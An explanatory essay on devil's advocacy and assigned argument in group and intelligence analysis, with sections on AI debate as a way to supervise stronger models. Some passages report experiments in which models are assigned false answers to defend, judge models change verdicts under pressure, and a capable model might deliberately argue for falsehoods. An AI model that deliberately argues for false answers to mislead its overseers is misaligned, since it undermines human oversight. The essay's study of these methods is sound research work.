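# Does assigned adversarial argument improve judgment? Evidence from intelligence analysis and its use in AI debate

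## What assigned argument is and how to tell whether it helped

People often have to judge matters they cannot check for themselves. A minister reads an estimate of a foreign army's intentions without having met the informants behind it. A patient weighs a surgeon's advice without surgical training. Professional analysts are often not much better placed. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a manual of analytic techniques, lists incomplete and ambiguous information among the perennial problems of intelligence. A common piece of advice is to assign someone to argue the other side. This may expose a mistake, but it may also lead the judge to abandon a correct answer, so whoever sets up the procedure needs a way to tell which happens more often.

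Assigned argument means arguing a position because it is one's job, whatever one believes. Authentic dissent is disagreement by someone who holds the opposing view. A defence lawyer may not believe that the client is innocent, whereas a juror who holds out for acquittal against the other eleven normally does. Even if both make the same argument, the juror's conviction is weak additional evidence, since something in the trial must have produced it. The lawyer would have argued for acquittal in any case, so listeners can weigh only the content of the lawyer's argument.

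### The procedures

Devil's advocacy means appointing a person or office to criticise the favoured view. The Catholic Church created the original office in the sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how William Colby, then head of US intelligence, proposed something similar after his agencies failed to foresee that war. Dialectical inquiry, a related method, presents a full counter-plan instead of only criticising the favoured plan.

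Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) does not require an opponent. The analyst uses a matrix to rate how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Richards Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* presents the method as a way to correct analysts' habit of picking the answer they suspect is right and stopping once they find evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers too. Evidence matters when it is diagnostic, meaning it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. In Heuer's medical analogy, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is.

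In competitive analysis, a second team assesses the same evidence as the official analysts. The best-known case is the Team A/Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts wrote their own assessment of Soviet strategic forces. If the organiser picks the second team's members for views they already hold, the procedure is closer to authentic dissent than to assigned argument.

AI debate is a recent proposal for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than the people overseeing them. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, chooses between them. Proponents hope that defending a false answer is harder than exposing it. In most experiments, researchers assign each model an answer to defend, so one model argues for a false answer.

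### What argument can do to a judgment

Assigned argument may bring out facts that only one person knew. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied groups of three choosing among four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best candidate alone, but the pooled facts clearly favoured one. When all three members began with the same wrong favourite, 7 percent of groups found the best candidate. When they began with different favourites, all of them wrong, 26 percent did. When one member favoured the best candidate from the start, 62 percent did, and every group whose members all had the full information chose correctly. However, the disagreement in these groups was authentic, not assigned. The philosopher Agnes Callard suggests in an essay for The Point that a devil's advocate is also well placed to look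 for unshared information, because she has no wish to agree with everyone else. This conjecture about motives is plausible, but Callard offers no test of it.

An opponent also has a reason to check steps that the favoured side skipped. Argument can be useful even if the verdict stays the same. A judge whose confidence falls from 90 to 65 percent after hearing a decent case for the other side may ask for more evidence, or hedge, before acting. If the evidence for the original answer was weak, that fall in confidence is an improvement.

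The harms are the reverse of these benefits. A skilled advocate for a false answer can persuade a judge who was right, or the judge can become more committed to their original view. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes an example of the second harm in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants used computers to discuss compensation for an injury and read identically worded scripted objections from someone who either believed them or was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Those who faced the devil's advocate afterwards listed more thoughts in favour of their own starting position than those who faced the believer. Nemeth attributes this to people engaging differently with a role-player, whom they have no prospect of persuading.

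### The measures

Accuracy is the share of judgments that are correct. It suits questions with a definite answer, such as which of two statements is true.

Researchers often score numerical estimates by mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimates and the true values. The estimate can be a probability. Someone who puts 80 percent on a claim has an error of 0.2 if the claim proves true and 0.8 if it proves false.

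Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims prove true. When a well-calibrated judge gives claims a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them are true. A well-calibrated judge can still be of little use, for instance by saying 50 percent every time on questions where half the answers are yes. Many studies therefore report the Brier score, which averages the squared errors of the stated probabilities and so rewards both calibration and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A perfect score is zero, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25.

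Always answering 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 after either an AI debate or consultancy, a comparison condition in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Debate did clearly better than consultancy but only slightly better than a constant 50 percent, and the judges in the consultancy condition would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time.

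Process measures record how people reached a judgment, not whether it was right. Nemeth counted thoughts and noted which side each one favoured. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared authentic dissent with devil's advocacy among 201 employees and managers by measuring how evenly they searched for information on both sides. Discussion time and the number of solutions people propose are also process measures.

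A better process does not always produce a better decision. Considering both sides helps most when the first view was wrong. When it was right, considering the other side can lead people to switch to a wrong answer. Whether decisions improve overall depends on how often the first view is right and how well people tell good arguments from bad. Some process studies could not test this because their tasks had no correct answer. In Nemeth's injury case, for example, there is no correct amount of compensation for pain and suffering.

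Studies that measured both discussion and accuracy show that groups can discuss a problem more fully without being much more accurate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Felix Brodbeck and others in which groups with one dissenting member talked for longer, and learned more from each other, than groups that agreed from the start. Only 5 percent of the groups with a dissenter solved the problem, compared with none of the groups that agreed. In the 2006 experiment, groups in which all three members disagreed brought more information into the discussion than groups with a lone dissenter, but were right just as often (43 and 44 percent). Process measures like these can help explain why accuracy changed, but they can't replace measuring accuracy.

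### Counting both flows

Suppose a judge makes 100 judgments unaided and gets 60 right. After hearing argument on all 100, the judge corrects 15 of the 40 wrong judgments but is misled on 6 of the 60 right ones.

| | Right after argument | Wrong after argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right unaided | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong unaided | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 60 to 69 because 15 wrong judgments were corrected and 6 sound ones were lost. Reporting only the 15 corrections would overstate the benefit, and reporting only the net gain of 9 would hide the 6 losses. If those 6 were the judgments where a mistake mattered most, the procedure may have done harm overall despite the better score.

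The two flows also determine whether the result will carry over to another judge. If *a* is the share of judgments that are right unaided, *c* is the share of wrong judgments that argument corrects, and *m* is the share of right judgments that it overturns, then accuracy after argument is *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*c*. This exceeds *a* only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *m*). In the example, *c* is 15/40, or 0.375, and *m* is 6/60, or 0.10, so the break-even point is about 79 percent. At the same rates, a judge who was right 90 percent of the time unaided would drop to about 85 percent. In practice, an abler judge is probably harder to mislead, so the rates would not stay fixed. That is a reason to measure them separately for each kind of judge rather than assume that a procedure that helped novices will help experts.

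Real data show how misleading a one-way count can be. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true, showed them a debate or a consultancy, and asked again. Their percentages convert into these numbers of people:

| | Judges | Right before | Corrected | Misled | Right after |
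|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 19 | 4 | 53 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 16 | 18 | 39 |

Consultancy corrected 16 of the 39 judges who started out wrong (41 percent), and debate corrected 19 of 54 (35 percent). But consultancy also misled 44 percent of those who started out right, compared with 11 percent for debate, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two. Judges in the consultancy condition became no more accurate, even though their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

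The two-way count also rules out the possibility that the debate group improved simply by guessing again. The group began below 50 percent on a question with two options, so new guesses would on average have moved it up towards 50. But guessing again would overturn right and wrong answers at about the same rate, and these judges were more than three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. The groups are small, so the exact rates are unreliable.

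A count of changed verdicts can show that a judge became less accurate, but on its own it can't show whether the judge yields more readily when it is right. *Jagged Judges* (2026) put AI models that serve as judges under pressure to change their verdicts. At five of the six levels of pressure, 56 to 63 percent of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct answer, and at the sixth 70 percent did. Accuracy therefore fell at every level, but the models may simply have had more right verdicts to change than wrong ones. If a judge starts with 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones and yields at random, about 80 percent of its changes will be for the worse, a higher share than at any level in the study.

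### Compared with what

Whether argument helps, and by how much, depends on what it is compared with. In the invented example, hearing the argument raises the judge's score from 60 to 69, a gain of 9 points over deciding without any argument. Suppose the same judge would have scored 72 after spending the same amount of time with a neutral summary of the facts. Then the improvement came from the information, and the adversarial format lowered the score by 3 points. Compared with a one-sided adviser who left the judge at 55, the same score of 69 is a gain of 14 points.

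Much of the research on AI debate compares it with consultancy, partly because consultancy resembles ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in something like a consultancy. But experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the result depends heavily on that choice. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, accuracy went from 63 to 70 percent with debate and from 61 to 60 percent with consultancy, so debate finished 10 points ahead. Their detailed counts imply that judges ended up right about 84 percent of the time when the consultant defended the truth and about 37 percent when it did not. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 70 percent of the time, consultancy would match debate, and with a more reliable consultant it would do better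 than debate.

Whether the even split is fair depends on the purpose. For someone deciding how to take advice from a mostly reliable system, it makes the consultant wrong too often. For someone worried that a capable model may deliberately argue for false answers, the consultant should often be wrong, and half the time may not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) does not force the consultant to defend a falsehood. A stronger model gives an answer, and the paper compares a weaker judge's verdicts after debate, after consultancy and after seeing the answer alone. With these comparisons, a designer can tell whether adding a critic improves on one-sided advice and whether either is better than no argument at all.

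## Appointing a devil's advocate: what the experiments found

A group can set up a devil's advocate in a few minutes. Before the group settles on a view, its leader asks one member to criticise whatever the others favour. The instruction can be quite loose. Roberto (2012), in *Devil's Advocates*, describes an experiment in which he and his colleagues asked the advocate only to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently.

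Management researchers have also used a stricter routine, in which a group of four splits into two pairs. The first pair writes down a recommendation and its assumptions, and the second pair criticises both in writing. The first pair then revises, and the exchange continues until all four accept the result. In dialectical inquiry, the second pair instead builds a rival plan on contrary assumptions.

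Practical advice is mostly about how the advocate should behave. Chief Learning Officer's *Cultivating Constructive Devil's Advocates* describes a good advocate as someone who asks thoughtful questions instead of just saying no, and who treats the role as a skill that takes practice and coaching. A leader can also rotate the role so that colleagues don't come to see one person as a constant complainer.

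### Experiments in which the role helped

In many of the early experiments, the devil's advocate's critique was a written document. Every participant read an expert's recommendation, and some also read either the critique or a rival plan. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk combined the results statistically in a meta-analysis. Participants who read a critique did better than those who had only the expert's advice. A rival plan gave no such advantage on ill-structured tasks, such as planning a company's strategy, where no set method leads to a right answer. Valacich and Schwenk later gave a more favorable summary in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both techniques led to better group performance than expert advice alone.

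Schweiger and Finger (1984) had doubts about this research. Much of it used an artificial prediction task, in which people learn to estimate a quantity from several cues that are only loosely related to it. Researchers can score errors on such a task because it has a right answer, but it has little in common with a strategy meeting. Schweiger and Finger's own results suggested that the order in which people saw the material could matter, and they questioned how earlier experimenters had put the two methods into practice. A comparison with the expert's advice alone also can't separate the value of criticism from that of reading a second document.

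In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared live groups that used devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or consensus. Raters scored the recommendations and assumptions from both adversarial methods higher than those of the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to continue working together. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) ran the same comparison over a longer period with fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning at work, and the adversarial methods again performed better.

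These are better tests than the paper critiques, because people had to argue with each other. But a strategy case has no correct answer, so "quality" means what raters thought of the written plan. Having to answer objections probably makes a plan look more thorough, whether or not the plan would work. The routine also makes people write down and revise their assumptions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that, across the literature on assigned dissent, the benefit may come from the structure the technique gives a discussion rather than from the dissent.

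The experiments do not settle whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. In the 1986 study, dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* found the reverse with 25 groups on a complex planning task, though the devil's advocacy groups also took longer to produce a plan. Because every group used one of the two methods, that experiment cannot show whether either was better than ordinary discussion.

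The favourable experiment most relevant to accuracy is the one Roberto describes, which *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports in full. Its task was a murder mystery with a definite culprit, devised by the psychologist Garold Stasser. Each team member held a clue that nobody else had, and the team could identify the culprit only by combining the clues. Stasser had found that groups did worse at this than individuals, because members tended not to share what only they knew. Waddell and his colleagues gave one member of some teams the advocate's role and let the other teams discuss the case freely. The teams with an advocate made better decisions.

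The advocate's questions likely helped by drawing out clues. Nicholson cites a review of 25 years of such experiments, which found a correlation of 0.56 between how much unshared information groups pooled and the quality of their decisions. That is strong for this kind of research. But Roberto told a reader who asked about the methods that the researchers did not watch the advocates at work. Also, nobody on the control teams was told to question assumptions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the role from the effect of a reminder to think critically. The result might have been similar if the leader had asked everyone to think critically.

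But teams with an advocate also had more affective conflict, meaning personal friction rather than disagreement about the task. Waddell and colleagues worry that this could make a good decision harder to carry out, and they recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. They add that the benefit of an advocate may shrink when the first impression points more strongly to the wrong answer.

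### Experiments in which it fell short

Charlan Nemeth's injury-compensation experiment, cited earlier as an example of possible harm, tested whether a devil's advocate could reproduce the effects of a real dissenter. According to her article for Spirituality & Health, she kept everything else constant. Each participant sat behind a partition in a group of four, and the experimenters had written every message that seemed to come from the other three. Awards could exceed $525,000, but every participant initially favored less than $150,000. Two of the simulated members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued for a high award as a sincere believer, or made the same argument in the role of devil's advocate.

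Participants who faced the believer produced the most thoughts that didn't just paraphrase the case or other people's comments, and those thoughts considered both sides. The advocate prompted the defensive thinking described earlier. Because the words were identical, the difference must come from what participants knew about the speaker.

Nemeth concludes that the technique "appears to do the reverse" of what its users want, but her evidence supports a narrower claim because she reports only a comparison between the advocate and the believer. To show that an advocate makes people more one-sided, she would have to compare the advocate with the groups in which nobody objected. An advocate in a real meeting can also look for facts, answer replies and drop a weak objection. Nemeth's fixed script prevents this, so her design measures only the effect of the label "devil's advocate".

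Her second experiment varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same prepared objections in every condition. In one condition the accomplice was presented as an authentic dissenter. In the other three the accomplice was presented as a devil's advocate, and participants either did not know the advocate's real opinion, knew that the advocate agreed with the majority, or knew that the advocate believed the position being argued. Afterwards participants listed as many solutions as they could.

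Participants who had faced the authentic dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced an advocate. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure. Even the advocate whom everybody knew to be sincere produced none of the benefit, though she held the same belief as the authentic dissenter, used the same words, and differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to speak.

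*Productive conflict in group decision making* is the best evidence on people who make decisions for a living. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Christa Jochims and Dieter Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Half the groups of each kind used devil's advocacy, so each of the four conditions had about 17 groups. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to keep the search for information balanced, partly because it lowered the group's confidence. This does not mean that devil's advocacy is useless.

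Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, applied the same combination of real and assigned dissent to a different problem, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over a series of decisions, and escalation fell in the groups that had both a real difference of opinion and an appointed advocate. Perhaps the role made it easier for the real dissenter to keep objecting, or gave the others a reason to take the objections seriously. The experiment measured persistence, not whether the choices were right. Persisting with a losing project is sometimes sensible, and the researchers discuss how rational their groups' behaviour was.

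### Dissent that helps even when it is wrong

A real dissenter can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. In the hidden-information experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, where groups were choosing an airline pilot, disagreement helped groups in which every member began with a wrong favourite.

The videotapes suggest why. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average, against 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. One group that agreed mentioned no facts at all. Its members shared their preferences, found that they all favored the same candidate, and stopped. The longer discussions in the groups that disagreed also brought out more about the candidate nobody had proposed, and this accounted statistically for those groups' better results.

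The finding is fragile, though. Only 2 of the 28 groups that began in agreement found the best candidate, and if one more had done so, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant on the test the researchers used. An earlier experiment by Stasser and William Titus in 1985 did not find the same benefit. In that experiment, 12 percent of the groups with conflicting information solved the problem, compared with 24 percent of those without. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that Stasser and Titus gave people conflicting facts and hoped that conflicting preferences would follow, which happened as planned in at most 15 of 57 groups. This objection is fair and makes the earlier result weak evidence against dissent, but it does not strengthen the later result.

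If groups decide better when they discuss the facts at length, an advocate should be able to help by starting that discussion, which would fit the murder-mystery result. But other experiments have lengthened discussion without improving decisions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that members also have to become less attached to their first choice. Nemeth's participants seem to have become more attached to theirs when they faced an advocate than when they faced someone who sincerely disagreed.

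### Why the findings differ

The favourable and unfavourable experiments mostly asked different questions.

| Experiment | What the advocate was compared with | What the researchers measured | Result for the advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwenk's meta-analysis | An expert's advice alone | Performance on prediction and planning tasks | Better |
| Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan | Consensus discussion | Rated quality of plans | Better |
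| Waddell and colleagues | Free discussion | Decisions in a murder mystery | Better |
| Nemeth, first experiment | A believer with the same script | Balance of thoughts | Worse |
| Nemeth, second experiment | A believer with the same script | Number and quality of solutions | Worse |
| *Productive conflict* | Real disagreement in the group | Bias in the search for information | Worse |
| Greitemeyer and colleagues | Unstructured discussion | Escalation of commitment | Less escalation in mixed groups |

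An appointed devil's advocate usually helps compared with no criticism at all, but does worse than someone who sincerely disagrees, so both supporters and critics of the practice can cite evidence. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, argue that dissent should be authentic and that role-playing is less effective. McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026), in *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, begin from the unqualified statement that devil's advocacy improves group decisions. Their own four studies, with 1,481 participants in all, develop a questionnaire that measures how inclined people are to take the role, and do not test whether it improves decisions.

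Someone running a meeting should therefore first find out whether anybody already disagrees, ideally by asking for written opinions before the discussion starts. If somebody does, that person should argue the opposing view. If the group really is unanimous, the leader can appoint an advocate instead. Appointing one may also give cover to a dissenter who would otherwise keep quiet.

It is much less certain that the fallback makes a group more accurate. Of the experiments in the table, only the prediction tasks and the murder mystery have right answers. The mystery's designers split up the clues so that nobody could see the solution alone, which leaves few correct first judgments for an advocate to overturn. The pilot-selection task has the same limitation, because only 11 percent of people in a pretest picked the best candidate from the facts that one group member would see. Such tasks can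 show that criticism corrects errors, but they can hardly show how often it talks a group out of a correct answer, which is the greater worry for a competent group.

### What a dissent tells the listener

One explanation for the gap between assigned advocates and sincere dissenters is that sincere dissent is itself evidence that an estimate is wrong. Suppose 20 percent of an intelligence service's estimates are wrong, and an analyst who reviews them dissents from 30 percent of the wrong ones and 10 percent of the right ones. For 100 estimates, the numbers are as follows:

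| | Analyst dissents | Analyst agrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Estimate right | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Of the 14 estimates that draw a dissent, 6 are wrong, so learning of the dissent should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of error from 20 to 43 percent, even before the reader hears the analyst's reasons. The analyst misses 14 of the 20 errors, but the dissent is still informative because it is three times as likely when the estimate is wrong as when it is right. Agreement is less informative, lowering the chance of error to about 16 percent.

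If an appointed advocate dissents from all 100 estimates and 20 of them are wrong, a reader who learns only that the advocate objected to an estimate should still put its chance of being wrong at 20 percent. The same applies to a standing office that must challenge every estimate, such as Israel's, and to an AI model instructed to argue against its own answer.

The advocate's arguments can still be informative. Suppose that 20 of 100 estimates are wrong, and that the advocate finds an objection the analysts cannot answer for 60 percent of the wrong estimates and 30 percent of the right ones. The advocate then has unanswered objections to 12 wrong estimates and 24 right ones, so an unanswered objection raises the chance of error from 20 to 33 percent. If the advocate tries hard and finds no such objection, the chance falls to 12.5 percent. A reader should therefore consider how well the analysts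 answered the objection and ignore the fact that the advocate objected. An advocate who is lazy, or who makes every objection sound equally serious, removes most of the information the procedure could provide.

The calculation is a sound account of how much weight a dissent deserves, but it does not explain Nemeth's second experiment. If her participants had treated dissent as evidence, the three advocates should have had different effects. With the invented rates above, an advocate known to believe her own objections would raise the estimated chance of error to 43 percent, the same as an authentic dissenter would. An advocate of unknown opinion would leave it at 20 percent, and one known to side with the majority would lower it to 16 percent. Nemeth found no difference between the three advocates, and the sincere advocate did worse than the authentic dissenter, although participants had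 the same information about their beliefs.

Speaking up unasked takes some courage, so a volunteer may reveal a stronger conviction than someone who believes the same thing but waits for the experimenter's request. That would make the volunteer's dissent better evidence, but it would not explain why the sincere advocate had no more effect than the insincere one. Nemeth's own explanation was that people engage differently with a role-player. If listeners treat the exchange as an exercise once they hear about the role, the advocate's private opinion may have little effect.

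That fits her results better, but she did not test it directly. She also counted solutions and did not ask participants how likely they thought it was that the majority was wrong. They may have given the sincere advocate's opinion proper weight as evidence and still felt no need to think of alternatives.

### What arguing an assigned side does to the advocate

The role also affects the person who plays it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied this at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. The study covered 19 motions and 473 debaters from 58 countries. Once they knew the motion and their side, debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and could not do research. Just before the debate, the researchers asked them how likely relevant factual claims were to be true, and paid them for accuracy.

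One motion expressed regret over the introduction of free movement in the European Union. Debaters had to estimate the probability that more than 35 percent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's zone without border checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for the United Kingdom, which would help the case for the motion. Across all motions, the proposing side rated facts that favoured the motion about 7 percentage points more likely than the opposing side did. It also rated proposing teams in other rooms about 6 points more likely to win than the opposing side did. Because the question was about other rooms, this gap does not reflect debaters' confidence in their own skill. Before sides were assigned, the two groups' factual beliefs had been the same.

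After an hour of debate, the gaps were about 5 points for facts and 8 for confidence, and neither change was larger than chance could explain. The debaters had been listening, since the number of arguments they could name for the other side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. In a survey on the second day of the online competitions, the gap in factual beliefs was still about four-fifths as large as it had been right after the debates. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on facts, but just as much in their confidence. Raising the prize for an accurate answer from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference.

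The debaters were less accurate than the competition's adjudicators, who answered the same questions but had no side to argue. The chance of winning the prize was one minus the squared error of the stated probability, so subtracting the average chance of winning from one gives the Brier score, where lower is better. The adjudicators' average chance of winning was 0.693, which gives a Brier score of 0.307. The debaters scored 0.344 with the small prize and 0.347 with the large one. Adjudicators are more experienced, which may explain some of the difference. Both groups found the questions hard, and would have done better by answering 50 percent every time, which scores 0.25.

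The effects are small compared with earlier laboratory findings, about a fifth of the average size. Laboratory researchers may have picked topics on which people are easily swayed, and journals may have preferred striking results. In one of the older experiments, by Linda Babcock and colleagues, pairs of people negotiated a settlement in a fictitious lawsuit. Their views of a fair settlement were further apart if they learned which party they represented before reading the case. Svenja Hippel and Sven Hoeppner repeated the experiment in 2019 and found an effect about half as large, according to Schwardmann and colleagues.

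Vaidis (2024) reports a larger replication, across many laboratories, of a classic experiment on attitude change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote an essay in favour of higher tuition fees were more likely to shift their attitude than students who wrote on a neutral subject. It made no difference whether the experimenters let them choose what to write or told them. This counts against the theory behind the original experiment, in which choice was central. It also means that appointing someone to argue a case can be enough to change that person's mind.

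Selective search explains part of the bias. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and they estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14 percent of the bias on facts and 44 percent of the bias in confidence. The debaters knew their side had been assigned at random, but they still did not fully correct for the imbalance. Adjudicators who were asked to predict the average answers on each side expected a gap of about 8 points in confidence, which was nearly right. So people who know the effect well can predict it in others, but this knowledge evidently does not protect the debaters themselves.

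The lawsuit experiment implies that the future advocate should read the evidence and write down a judgment before learning about the role. If the advocate also has a vote, the group should count that earlier judgment. An advocate who says after the meeting "I've actually come round to this view" may be sincere, but the assignment could have produced that conviction whether or not the view is correct. The group should therefore consider the advocate's new arguments but give very little extra weight to the change of mind.

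Debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side got slightly higher marks from the adjudicators, though the evidence for this is weak. If the effect is real, whoever picks an advocate faces a trade-off, because someone who half believes the case may present it better but be a poorer judge of it.

### Considering the opposite without an advocate

A simpler option is to have each person argue against their own view in private. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite: A corrective strategy for social judgment*, tested this in two experiments with 150 participants. In the first, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read studies of whether it deters murder. People usually find more faults in a study whose results they dislike. The researchers told some participants to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way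 if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

The second experiment dealt with how people test their impressions of someone's personality, which they tend to do by asking questions that will confirm what they already think. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the appeal to fairness did, so people needed a specific task, not just general encouragement. This comparison is stronger than those in most of the research on advocates, because the control group was also told to think carefully.

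Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen. In a real-world setting, they asked some experts to list arguments against the number before giving an estimate, and the number then influenced those experts less. Here too, the technique reduced bias. But moving away from an anchor does not guarantee a more accurate estimate unless the anchor is known to be misleading, and an expert who discounts a good number will do worse.

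The private exercise avoids several problems with an appointed advocate. It causes no friction, nobody has to perform, and there is no role-player for the others to dismiss. Nemeth has doubts about devil's advocates, but in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she suggests that writing out at length why a decision is wrong may be the nearest substitute for a real dissenter. The exercise takes a few minutes, so a group can ask every member to do it before anyone speaks.

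Considering the opposite cannot supply facts that a person does not have. In the pilot-selection experiment, the best candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, but each member's information sheet listed all three weaknesses and only three of the strengths. The other four strengths were on the other two members' sheets, so a member who considered the opposite using only their own sheet would still have had no good reason to choose that candidate.

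## Keeping a permanent devil's advocate in an intelligence service

In an intelligence service, the same analysts may watch the same enemy for years while an early assumption shapes every later estimate. A devil's advocate appointed for one meeting goes back to ordinary work afterward, so some services give the task of objecting to a permanent office.

A permanent devil's advocate office needs powers that someone playing the role in a single meeting rarely needs. Its mandate determines whether it criticises an estimate's reasoning, argues for the opposite conclusion or writes a rival estimate. Without access to raw reports, its staff can only criticise other people's summaries. Its head must be senior enough to contradict experienced analysts and must have a way to reach ministers that those analysts can't block. Someone must also be required to reply to the office's papers, since otherwise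 the easiest response to an awkward one is to file it unanswered.

### The Israeli review department

Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. It created a review function the following year, according to *The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a history in Hebrew by three former insiders. The review department's best-known product is a formal opposing paper, called *ipcha mistabra* after a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". The department's head does not have to believe the paper's argument. If the argument persuades Aman's leaders, they know that something is wrong with the official estimate.

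In a chapter of case histories in the same book, department veterans Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel explain that the department writes dozens of papers a year, but only a few are formal opposing papers. Under a 2008 procedure, Aman's research division, which produces the official estimates, must reply in writing to each formal opposing paper, and the head of the division or of Aman must chair a discussion of it.

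Kashi, a colonel who ran the department, taught a method of forming a hypothesis before looking at the evidence. In April 2003 he demonstrated it to a class of naval intelligence officers. The accepted view was that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, had no good weapon against Israeli warships. Kashi asked whether Iran had anything suitable to supply, whether it would refuse a request from Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn down the offer. The class answered that Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and gave Hezbollah whatever it asked for, and they laughed at the idea that Hezbollah would decline. This implied that Israel had either failed to collect reports of such missiles or misunderstood the ones it had. Kashi then searched the files himself and found several reports, some of which pointed to a missile called the C-802.

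He wrote to naval intelligence the next day. Officers there drafted a reply saying that they knew about the reports and that Iran had no reason to give such a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation, but they never sent it. On 14 July 2006 Hezbollah hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* with a C-802 and killed four of the crew.

Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* cites this as a case where the advocate's opinion had an impact, and adds that the ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence had ruled out such a weapon. The case is good evidence that an outsider with access to the files can find what specialists have overlooked. It is poor evidence of impact, because the only effect came after the deaths, when Kashi's letter led the chief of staff to have the army redo its intelligence inquiry. Even and colleagues concede that the department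 changed neither the navy's estimate nor its preparations, and ask whether sending a letter was enough. Kashi had kept the question in a file that he reopened every month for three years, but he did not write to the navy again.

The 2008 procedure should have made that kind of silence harder, but two years later the research division ignored the procedure. In August 2010 the head of Aman asked for a paper opposing the analysts' forecast that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, would hand over power smoothly. The department's paper argued that the security establishment opposed a hereditary succession, and that suppressed public anger would probably break out around the time of Mubarak's death. The division neither replied nor held the required discussion. One section head did invite the department to present the paper to his analysts on 17 January 2011, eight days before the revolution began.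 When the analysts asked the presenters what they personally expected, the presenters predicted an orderly succession, much like the official estimate, but with a higher risk of mass protest than the analysts expected.

The analysts were right to ask, because the writers of a formal opposing paper make the best case for a conclusion without saying how likely they think it is. A reader making a decision needs both the argument and the estimate. If each side had given a numerical probability of mass protest, the analysts could have seen how large the disagreement was.

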